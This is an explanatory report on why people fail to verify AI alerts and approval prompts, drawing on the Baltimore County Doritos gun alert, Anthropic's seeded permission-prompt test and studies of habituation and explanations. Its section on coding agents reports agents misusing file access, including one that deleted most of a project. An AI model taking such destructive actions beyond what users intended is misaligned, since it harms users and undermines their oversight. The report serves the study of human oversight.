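# Making human checks of AI alerts happen: required verification, fewer false alarms and adapted explanations

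## What is an AI alert, and what counts as verifying it?

An AI alert is a message from an AI system that flags something for a person's attention or decision. Hospital software warns clinicians that a patient may be getting worse, security software picks out suspicious logins for an analyst, and school camera systems report objects that look like guns. Similarly, AI coding systems prompt a programmer to approve a command before it runs. The designers of these systems assume that a person will check the output before anyone acts on it, but people often don't under time pressure and after many alerts. Even a check done well can fail to stop the wrong action, as happened in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025.

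### From the camera to the police

Baltimore County's public schools use Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects resembling firearms. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the software estimates how likely a threat is, and that Omnilert's own monitoring staff review anything above a set threshold before the school is alerted. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its Department of School Safety then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nothing more should happen. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

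On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice when the software flagged what he was holding as a possible gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff, the first people to check the alert, looked at the image and wrongly passed it on. A company spokesperson told CBS News, for *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, that the image closely resembled a gun and that staff had verified and forwarded it "within seconds". Maryland's Inspector General for Education later investigated. The main finding, as reported by the Baltimore news outlet The Banner, was that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not only to the bag. The four students have since sued, alleging that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 per cent.

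The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the next people to review it, two school safety officials and a police officer who works with the schools, had correctly seen no threat and cancelled it. An automated cancellation notice went to everyone who had received the alert, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which draws on the students' complaint. The Inspector General counted fifteen recipients, five in the school system and ten in the police department.

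The school's principal had received the alert as a text message. She opened the link, watched the video and paused to enlarge the image. The Inspector General found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could lead a user to overlook the text that announced the cancellation. At 7:17, eleven minutes after her colleagues had closed the matter, she contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, he called the local precinct. The first patrol car arrived at 7:23 and at least five more followed. Many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. Allen told The Banner that week that he had already finished his snack and put the bag in his pocket, so the object that had triggered the alert was no longer in view. The principal told investigators that she noticed the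 cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

Some of the doubt about the alert seems not to have reached the officers. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand account of Ars Technica's reporting, quotes the principal as writing that the object "might not" be a weapon. According to the school system's own timeline, the officers responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The students also allege that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

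Omnilert maintains that its system "operated as designed", and the superintendent at the time defended it similarly, saying that the program raised an alert so that humans could take a look. That is a fair description of the software, but cancelling the alert closed only one route to the police, the one through the Department of School Safety. The principal still had the footage on her phone, from a notification meant for awareness, and she could contact an officer. This was enough to start an armed response, because no step between her and the patrol cars required anyone to check whether the alert was still active.

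The proposed remedies differ in whether they make the police response depend on a cancellation. The Inspector General recommended a review of how many people receive alerts, a switch from text messages to the Omnilert app, and training twice a year. (Administrators reportedly received in-person training before the system went live, but investigators were given no attendance logs and could not confirm it.) These recommendations would only make a cancellation harder to miss. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a web page by the civil rights group that represents the students, calls for dispatch systems that log cancellations automatically, dispatchers who must confirm an alert's status before they send officers, and a rule that nobody may override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. If these measures worked as intended, police would not be sent even if a principal missed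 the cancellation.

### Basic terms

The message of 7:04 p.m. was an AI alert. An *approval prompt* is a request for a person to allow or refuse an action proposed by an AI system, such as a coding assistant's request to delete a folder. People can usually carry on with other work if they ignore an alert, but the assistant can't continue until they answer an approval prompt, and the quickest way to let it continue is to say yes.

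An *explanation* is information the system gives about why it produced an output. For example, Omnilert's notifications can include an enlarged image that highlights the suspected weapon. *Verification* means checking an AI system's claim or proposed action against evidence that could show it to be wrong, before acting on it or dismissing it. For example, a pharmacist can verify a warning that a patient is allergic to penicillin by asking the patient and looking through the medical record.

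To *override* an alert is to dismiss it or act against it, rightly or wrongly. A doctor who prescribes a drug despite an interaction warning overrides the warning. The three officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert correctly overrode it. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News, for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that the principal then overrode the cancellation. This is true only if the principal knew about the cancellation, and school officials say she did not. The distinction matters for design because a rule about who may overrule a cancellation does not help someone who never saw it.

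A *false alarm* is an alert raised when the condition it reports is absent, as when a fall detector in a care home goes off because a resident dropped a pillow. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. If 5 of 100 fall alerts follow real falls, the PPV is 5 per cent.

The Baltimore figures show that an alert system's PPV depends on how "the condition it reports" is defined. The students cite the Inspector General in alleging that more than 99 per cent of the county's alerts were false positives, but Matthews points out that the Inspector General's findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same stream, about 400 of every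 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools and fewer than four required a call. Some of the alerts that reached the schools concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Nearly all the alerts may have been false if a true alert requires a real gun. The PPV is higher if an alert counts as true whenever the object was worth a trained person's attention, but it can't be calculated from the published percentages.

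PPV also differs from the confidence score attached to a single alert. The 90 per cent that the students cite was the software's estimate about one image, whereas PPV is the share of alerts that turned out to be true, calculated afterwards. A reviewer who confuses the two will expect nine out of ten such alerts to involve a gun, but fewer than one forwarded alert in a hundred needed the police.

### Seeing, acknowledging, reading and testing

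A person verifies an AI alert only by testing it against independent evidence. "Someone checked it" can also mean that a person saw the alert, acknowledged it (usually by tapping a button that records receipt), or read the system's explanation of why the software raised it.

Acknowledgement is the easiest of these for an organisation to record, but it is weak evidence of anything else. In their complaint, the students fault the principal for not acknowledging the cancellation notice. If she had tapped the button, the log would have looked better, but a person can clear a notification without reading it. Reading an explanation goes further, but it is still not enough, because the confidence score and highlighted box come from the same process that produced the alert. If the software has mistaken a hand for a pistol, it will draw the box around the hand and give a high score, so neither can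 expose the mistake.

Independent evidence is hard to define, because everyone who reviewed the Kenwood alert was looking at pictures from the school's own cameras. The workable test is whether the evidence would look the same if the software had reached the opposite conclusion. Raw footage passes this test because the camera would have recorded the same hand and bag whether or not the software flagged them, so the three officials could catch the error without a second camera. Evidence from outside the system would have been even stronger. Allen's coach had given him the crisps, so a phone call to the coach might have settled the question.

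Verification does not guarantee the right answer. Omnilert's monitoring staff had an image that could have shown them the alert was wrong, but they forwarded the alert anyway. One possible reason is the tendency to trust an automated alert even when the evidence contradicts it. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that schools train staff to recognise this tendency.

To count as verification, a check must also come before the decision it is meant to inform. The most decisive test of the Kenwood alert was the search of the students. Body-camera footage obtained by CBS News shows the officers approach and search Allen before they realise that the object was a bag of chips. The search compared the alert with evidence that could refute it, and did refute it, but only after officers had drawn their guns, so it did not count as verification for the decision to send armed police.

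### Two ways to fail without a check

When nobody verifies an alert, a person can act on a false one, as at Kenwood, or dismiss a true one. Acting on a false alert is a form of *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. A person may dismiss a true alert after seeing too many bad ones. For example, a nurse who has silenced twenty false alarms during a shift may silence the twenty-first while a patient is in real trouble. This decline in attention after many false, irrelevant or repeated alerts is called *alert fatigue*.

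Human checks of alerts also cannot correct errors in which the software raises no alert. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. Omnilert's system was running there but issued no alert before the gunfire began, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, an article in the security trade press. The company has claimed that the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading.

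Cases like Antioch help to explain why a vendor might choose to tolerate many false alarms. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system passes every possible gun to trained reviewers, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The choice is defensible, but it hands the work of sorting true from false to the reviewers, and the more they have to sort, the more depends on their attention. Changes that guard against one failure tend to make another more likely:

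| Change | Effect on false alerts | Effect on true alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The software sends only high-scoring alerts | Staff have fewer false alerts to act on | Some real guns produce no alert |
| The software sends anything that might be a gun | Staff have more false alerts to act on | Fewer guns go unreported, but tired reviewers may dismiss a true alert |
| Staff treat every alert as real until someone clears it | Police respond to more harmless objects | Staff dismiss fewer true alerts |
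| A second reviewer must agree before anyone calls the police | The second reviewer can stop a mistaken call | The call comes later, and the second reviewer may wrongly refuse |

The table shows only the direction of each effect. The sizes of the effects, and which failure is worse, depend on how often real threats occur, how good the software is and how carefully people look. A school weighing a missed shooting against guns pointed at four teenagers faces a different choice from a programmer weighing a deleted folder against a few seconds of delay.

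### What designers can change

Each of the four changes in the table makes people either readier or slower to act. A better check could in principle reduce both failures at once, and designers can pursue one in several ways. They can attach an explanation to each alert and let people choose whether to read it. They can make the check a required step, with a *soft stop*, which interrupts users but lets them dismiss it alone, or a *hard stop*, which blocks the action or allows it only after a third party agrees. They can use *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes people reason before they accept AI advice, for example by recording their own answer first. They can cut false alarms so that reviewers have more time for each remaining alert, and fit explanations to the user's expertise and available time. They can also stop asking for approvals that nobody examines, and keep the prompts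 for actions that people might realistically refuse. To find out whether reviewers are actually checking alerts, an organisation can use a *seeded test*, a case with a known answer that it places unannounced in the normal workload.

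## How often do people skip the check, and why?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has run what amounts to a seeded test on 1,053 people. Its product Claude Code is a *coding agent*, a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running many of those commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 Anthropic blog post, reports that the company recruited the testers through a research vendor for a paid coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

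The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated classifier, which the company now uses by default in place of most prompts, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and the other 110 got past both. People who review this badly add very little, even as a second check after the classifier.

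Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Tiredness can't be the main reason that about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early in a session.

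The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to support making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if one was wrecked, which probably made them more careless than a programmer with months of work on the machine. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent alone is not a reason to prefer the software. The 13.6 per cent is stronger as evidence about people, though it describes hired testers in an artificial setting.

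### Prompts in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This does not prove that they skip the check, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic compares this figure with how users respond when Claude asks them to approve a plan for a task. They reject 39 per cent of plans, so they are evidently willing to say no. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they have found a danger in it, so the gap between the 3 per cent and 39 per cent rejection rates reflects their preferences as well as how carefully they check.

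Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have turned off at least some permission requests, either by using the mode that bypasses them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions that control a computer directly). A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

Programmers report much the same behaviour. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of these developers, 64 per cent often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61 per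 cent often approved at least one kind without close review, against 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because an action can do damage that doesn't appear in the code under review, such as deleting a database.

Developers who knew of problems with agents were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish causation, but it gives little support to the idea that telling developers about incidents would make them review actions more closely.

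Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of these 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. In addition, 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and some who believe they read carefully may be wrong.

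Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses as well as actual losses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do; a few reports involved both. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The damage was unrecoverable in 40 per cent of the cases where the researchers could tell. These reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because people seldom post about sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

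People check much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant as it handled email, a trip to the airport and other errands. In one of three groups, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group blocked 59.6 per cent of these while allowing 94.1 per cent of the actions that the task required. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or roughly eight seconds per decision.

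These supervisors had advantages over Anthropic's testers, because they read descriptions in plain language, answered only 18 prompts and had good reason to refuse more than a third of them. Their errors were also less clear-cut. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The comparison doesn't show which condition made the difference, but it does show that people can refuse a fair share of unwanted actions without spending long on each.

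### Checks that could not find the error

People also carry out checks that cannot work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to build six small functions in Python with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions. Two others had a visible failure, where automated tests failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The last two had a silent defect, a mistake that the tests did not cover. Participants had to pass the tests before submitting their work, and the instructions warned them that a pass guaranteed only basic functionality.

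The programmers readily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39 per cent. Their rate rose with practice, from 27.8 per cent in the first round of three tasks to 51.4 per cent in the second, after they had seen their first-round results. It also ranged from 8 per cent for one defect to 75 per cent for another, so 39 per cent is not a rate to expect elsewhere. Stronger Python programmers tended to find more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

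Participants had little idea when they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5, and for 34 of 43 missed defects (79 per cent) the rating was 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Seeing their results did not make them significantly better at judging this in the second round. An organisation will therefore learn very little about whether reviewers are right by asking how sure they are. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

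Very few people skipped the check completely. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory tests, but in 23 cases they took only a generic step, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases they tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual one. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could expose the defect, but they missed what it meant in five of these and didn't complete the repair in four more. The other 26 cases accounted for nearly all of the successes.

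One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the total should have been zero. A programmer who tested only cancelled charges would have made a real effort to check the code but missed the mistake, however carefully they read the output. A log that recorded only whether people had run a test would count that test as a successful check.

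### Habituation

*Habituation* means that people respond less to something the more often they meet it, even if they haven't judged whether the next prompt is safe. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who worried about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. In the survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, since people may not notice the change or may not want to admit it.

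The number of prompts adds to the effect. The interviewee who had stopped caring also said that there was no way to go through them all, and another complained that using an agent to save time made little sense if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Repeated approval is therefore poor evidence of what a person wants. Someone who has clicked "allow" on forty file edits may trust the agent with files, or may have stopped reading after the tenth. The approvals look the same in both cases, so software that learns from them could turn a tired person's habit into a standing permission.

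### Repeated success

People also become less vigilant after a run of good results, because they conclude that the agent is reliable and further checks are a waste of time. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before designing their experiment, an AI user, said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8 per cent said they supervise an agent less closely once it has performed reliably.

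The programming experiment suggests that this can happen very quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one (40 per cent against 39 per cent), so any benefit from seeing the failure was brief.

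This reasoning is partly sound. An agent that has been right fifty times in a row is probably less likely to be wrong the next time, and checking every step with equal care would waste much of the day. But the track record people rely on is itself unreliable, because a silent defect that nobody notices looks like a success. Most of the participants who missed one were confident that the code was fine. Each error a reviewer overlooks makes the agent seem more reliable, which gives the reviewer a further reason to relax.

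Anthropic's experiment can't separate habituation from this kind of inference. By the fiftieth prompt, the testers had seen many prompts that looked alike, and presumably almost all of them had been harmless. The distinction matters for design because changing how the prompts look might counter habituation, but it would do nothing for someone who has reasonably concluded that the agent is usually right.

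### Prompts that give people nothing to check

Some reviewers couldn't verify an action even if they tried, because the prompt doesn't contain the evidence they need. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which technical users can sometimes judge but other people usually can't.

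Zhong and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A user had asked it to replace one word with another in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of shell script that tested whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. It also offered an option to stop asking about that editing command in future. Short commands can be just as hard to understand. A request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains. To check that code, they would have to leave the prompt and read the script.

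Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much difference the missing information makes. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself gives the problem away. The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt:

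| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

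Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the results were compatible with no further gain. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than would be expected in real use, which may have kept the volunteers alert. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. But those who saw only the short description could not have discovered that the file contained raw invoices, so telling them to pay more attention would not have helped.

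### Time pressure

Deadlines make people skip checks they would otherwise do. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything". This person would have the agent generate the code, test whether it worked and ship it. Another interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

Experiments with a time limit support the same conclusion, but they also show that another kind of pressure can have different effects. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recruited 302 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was wrong for half of the reviews. Each person worked under three payment schemes: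 a bonus of 50 cents for every correct answer, the same bonus with a loss of 80 cents for every wrong answer, and a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

The time limit lowered overall accuracy. Among participants who saw an explanation with the advice, it also made people less likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was right and less likely to keep their own when the AI was wrong. The limit allowed about as much time as people took without it, roughly 30 seconds per review, but with the clock on the screen they rushed and finished in about 20 seconds on average. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

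The threat of losing money slowed people down instead. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the advice. The effect on their reliance was small and depended on the explanation they saw. People who were shown which words had influenced the software's prediction made better use of correct advice under the threat than without it, and resisted wrong advice about as well. Those who received written explanations from a chatbot did somewhat worse on both counts. Pressure did not reliably predict either kind of reliance in the statistical models, so these differences may be partly noise. They are still a reason not to assume that every kind of pressure is harmful. Unlike a deadline, which cuts the time available for the check, a personal stake can give people a reason to spend longer on it.

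### Costs that fall on someone else

Checking an alert often takes one person's time and effort, while someone else is harmed if the check is skipped. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff forwarded the false gun alert within seconds, but the students were the ones who had police guns pointed at them. Anthropic's testers had no project at stake. After the programming experiment, one participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve much effort.

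Checking can be hard work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63 per cent of developers rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, even though most of them said that agents had reduced their workload overall. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey does not establish why, but it suggests that high stakes for other people are not enough to make a reviewer careful.

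A simple calculation shows how a sensible person can end up skipping a check that their employer needs. A check pays for the reviewer if:

chance of error × chance that the check reveals it × loss to the reviewer > cost of the check

Suppose that one command in a hundred is wrong, that a check reveals half of the errors, and that the reviewer needs 60 minutes to repair an error. Each check then saves the reviewer an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds. If the check takes 30 seconds, the reviewer loses time overall and will reasonably skip it. But if the whole organisation loses 600 minutes to the same error, because colleagues lose their work too, each check saves an average of 3 minutes. That is six times as long as the check takes, so the organisation wants every command checked.

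Checking a hundred commands would take 50 minutes, but would save the reviewer 30 minutes on average and the organisation 300. At 30 seconds per check, the reviewer saves time overall only if more than one command in 60 is wrong, while the organisation does if more than one in 600 is. Between these two error rates, their interests conflict. An agent can therefore become reliable enough that checking no longer benefits the reviewer but still benefits the organisation.

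Most other causes of skipping change the values in this calculation. A run of successes lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of error. An uninformative prompt makes a check less likely to reveal anything, or makes it take longer because the reviewer has to look for evidence elsewhere. A deadline makes each second spent checking matter more. Habituation fits less well, because a person who no longer takes in the prompt isn't deciding whether a check is worth the time. The formula also relies on people knowing the error rate, which they can't if they have missed some errors.

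Better prompts may not be enough to close the gap. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the prompt that showed consequences reduced unsafe approvals by about 31 percentage points compared with the short description, but it added 17 seconds to the median decision. If one request in a hundred were unsafe and each unsafe approval took up an hour of the reviewer's time, the prompt would save the reviewer an average of about 11 seconds per request, less than the 17 it added. An organisation with ten times as much at stake would save nearly two minutes per request. These estimates assume that the prompt would work as well when unsafe requests were rare, which the evidence on habituation makes doubtful.

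An organisation could instead make reviewers bear more of the loss, for example by penalising missed errors. None of the studies of approval prompts tested this, but Haduong and Smith's payment scheme comes close, and under it people spent more time but were not much more accurate. One likely reason is that people can barely tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones (unaided accuracy on these reviews is about 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50), and the participants had no other evidence to consult. A larger penalty gives people a reason to look harder, but it does not help them if there is no further evidence to find.

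## Do optional explanations lead people to verify?

Many approval prompts give people nothing to check. One remedy is to show the reasons behind each alert or request and let people look at them when they want to. Suppose hospital software warns a nurse that a patient is getting worse. If the explanation shows that the main reason was a very low blood pressure reading, and the nurse knows the cuff had slipped off, she can see that the alert is probably false. Without the explanation, she would have to examine the patient or guess. An explanation can also reveal that the software used information it shouldn't have, such as a loan applicant's race.

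For an explanation to correct a mistake in this way, the user has to open it, read it, be able to test it against other evidence, and then change the decision. Moderate losses at each step therefore add up to a large one. If each step succeeded in 80 per cent of the cases that reached it, users would correct about 41 per cent of the mistakes that explanations could expose. If each succeeded half the time, they would correct about 6 per cent.

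### Opening the explanation

Most experiments show everyone the explanation, so they can't measure how many people would choose to look at it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, gave people that choice. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and considered pairs of real $10,000 loan applications from unemployed people. An AI system had rated one borrower in each pair low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both. The study had 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026), *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, an article about the research.

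About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings when these were optional, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation of them, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the borrower repaid the loan. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that those paid by repayment were 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 per cent, more likely to avoid the explanation. These figures imply that about 45 per cent of those on the fixed bonus avoided it, compared with about 54 per cent of those paid by repayment. The group paid by repayment was also more likely to look at the risk rating, so they had not lost interest in the AI's output.

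The effect of pay nearly vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. If people had skipped the explanation only to save time, this change should have made little difference. Chan interprets the result as wilful ignorance, meaning that people who stood to gain from the AI's recommendation preferred not to find out that it had marked a borrower down for race or gender. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), a plan registered before the data collection, lists the choice to see the explanation as a primary outcome, so the finding is less likely to be a chance result selected from many comparisons.

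The people who skipped the explanation were avoiding a moral problem more than a factual check, because learning that the AI had used race would not have shown that its risk rating was inaccurate. A nurse reading a fall alert has no such motive. But a programmer who wants a coding agent to get on with the job also has a reason not to look, because finding a problem would interrupt the work, and skipping the explanation postpones the interruption.

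Chan's second experiment found that people may also skip explanations because they don't work out how useful they would be, a reason unrelated to conscience. An AI system had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the label if it rested on the gap. Yet they offered 25.6 per cent less for the explanation than before. Their offers rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when someone took them through this reasoning.

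The nurse who knows about the slipped cuff likewise has more to gain from the explanation than a colleague who knows nothing about the patient, because she can combine it with what she saw. But if she behaves like Chan's participants, she will feel that she already knows enough and not open it.

### Reading it

Designers can display the explanation with every output instead of making it optional, but people may still not read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed how 283 people used the records of 15 university students to predict whether each would graduate or drop out. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation, with the most influential entries highlighted in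 the student's record, with a bar chart of how much each entry had counted, or with the same information written out as text.

People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer to show they were paying attention, and 87 per cent of those who received it missed it. The researchers at first concluded that hardly anyone had taken the study seriously. They changed their minds when they found that people who gave their final answer within two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those who took more than twenty seconds.

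The hidden instruction was a poor test because it appeared with the easiest of the 15 students, and everyone who saw it had already chosen the same answer as the AI. Across the study, people spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that didn't. This is a reasonable way to save effort, because someone who has looked at the record and reached the same conclusion has less need of the AI's reasons. It fails when the person and the AI have made the same mistake, because nothing prompts a second look. People who receive AI alerts may also have no view of their own when the alert arrives, and so no disagreement to make them curious.

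The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on their own to 72.3 per cent with the AI's suggestions. However, they would have scored about 73 per cent by accepting every suggestion, so their review added nothing to overall accuracy.

Even people who read an explanation may spend less time on the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested software that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when too many people are due to work. Twelve of the 16 participants were ward managers or their assistants, nearly all very experienced in planning shifts, and the other four were registered nurses. They wore eye-tracking glasses while accepting or declining six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing",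 always visible in grey text below the suggestion.

With explanations, the median share of viewing time people spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent, while the share spent on the panel of suggestions rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent. Their decisions barely changed. They accepted an average of 4.50 out of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent verification and served mainly as reassurance. They compare the explanations to "placebic" ones, which increase trust whatever their content.

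The participants generally liked the explanations, and five said these made them more willing to act on the suggestions. Three had not noticed the explanations.

The eye-tracking result fits the researchers' interpretation but does not prove it. Extra text will attract some attention whatever it contains. A planner who reads that a shift is overstaffed may also find the relevant part of the plan faster, which would be an improvement. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have needed to include some bad suggestions and see whether people caught fewer of them when an explanation was present. They counted how many suggestions people accepted but did not assess whether people were right to accept them.

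### Explanations that persuade

Spillner and colleagues knew what had happened to each student, so they could separate good suggestions from bad ones. The text and the bar chart held participants' attention longest and changed the most minds. The text held attention roughly four times as long as a suggestion with no explanation, and the bar chart roughly three times as long. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds that the participant switched to the AI's answer were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart.

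Switching to the AI's answer is an improvement only if the AI is right. Across all groups, people switched in 48 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 34 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But people with no previous experience of AI who read the text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73 per cent) as when it was right (77 per cent). People with experience of AI who read the same text did better, at 37 and 51 per cent, though they also rejected about half of the AI's good corrections. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not test the differences between these smaller groups statistically.

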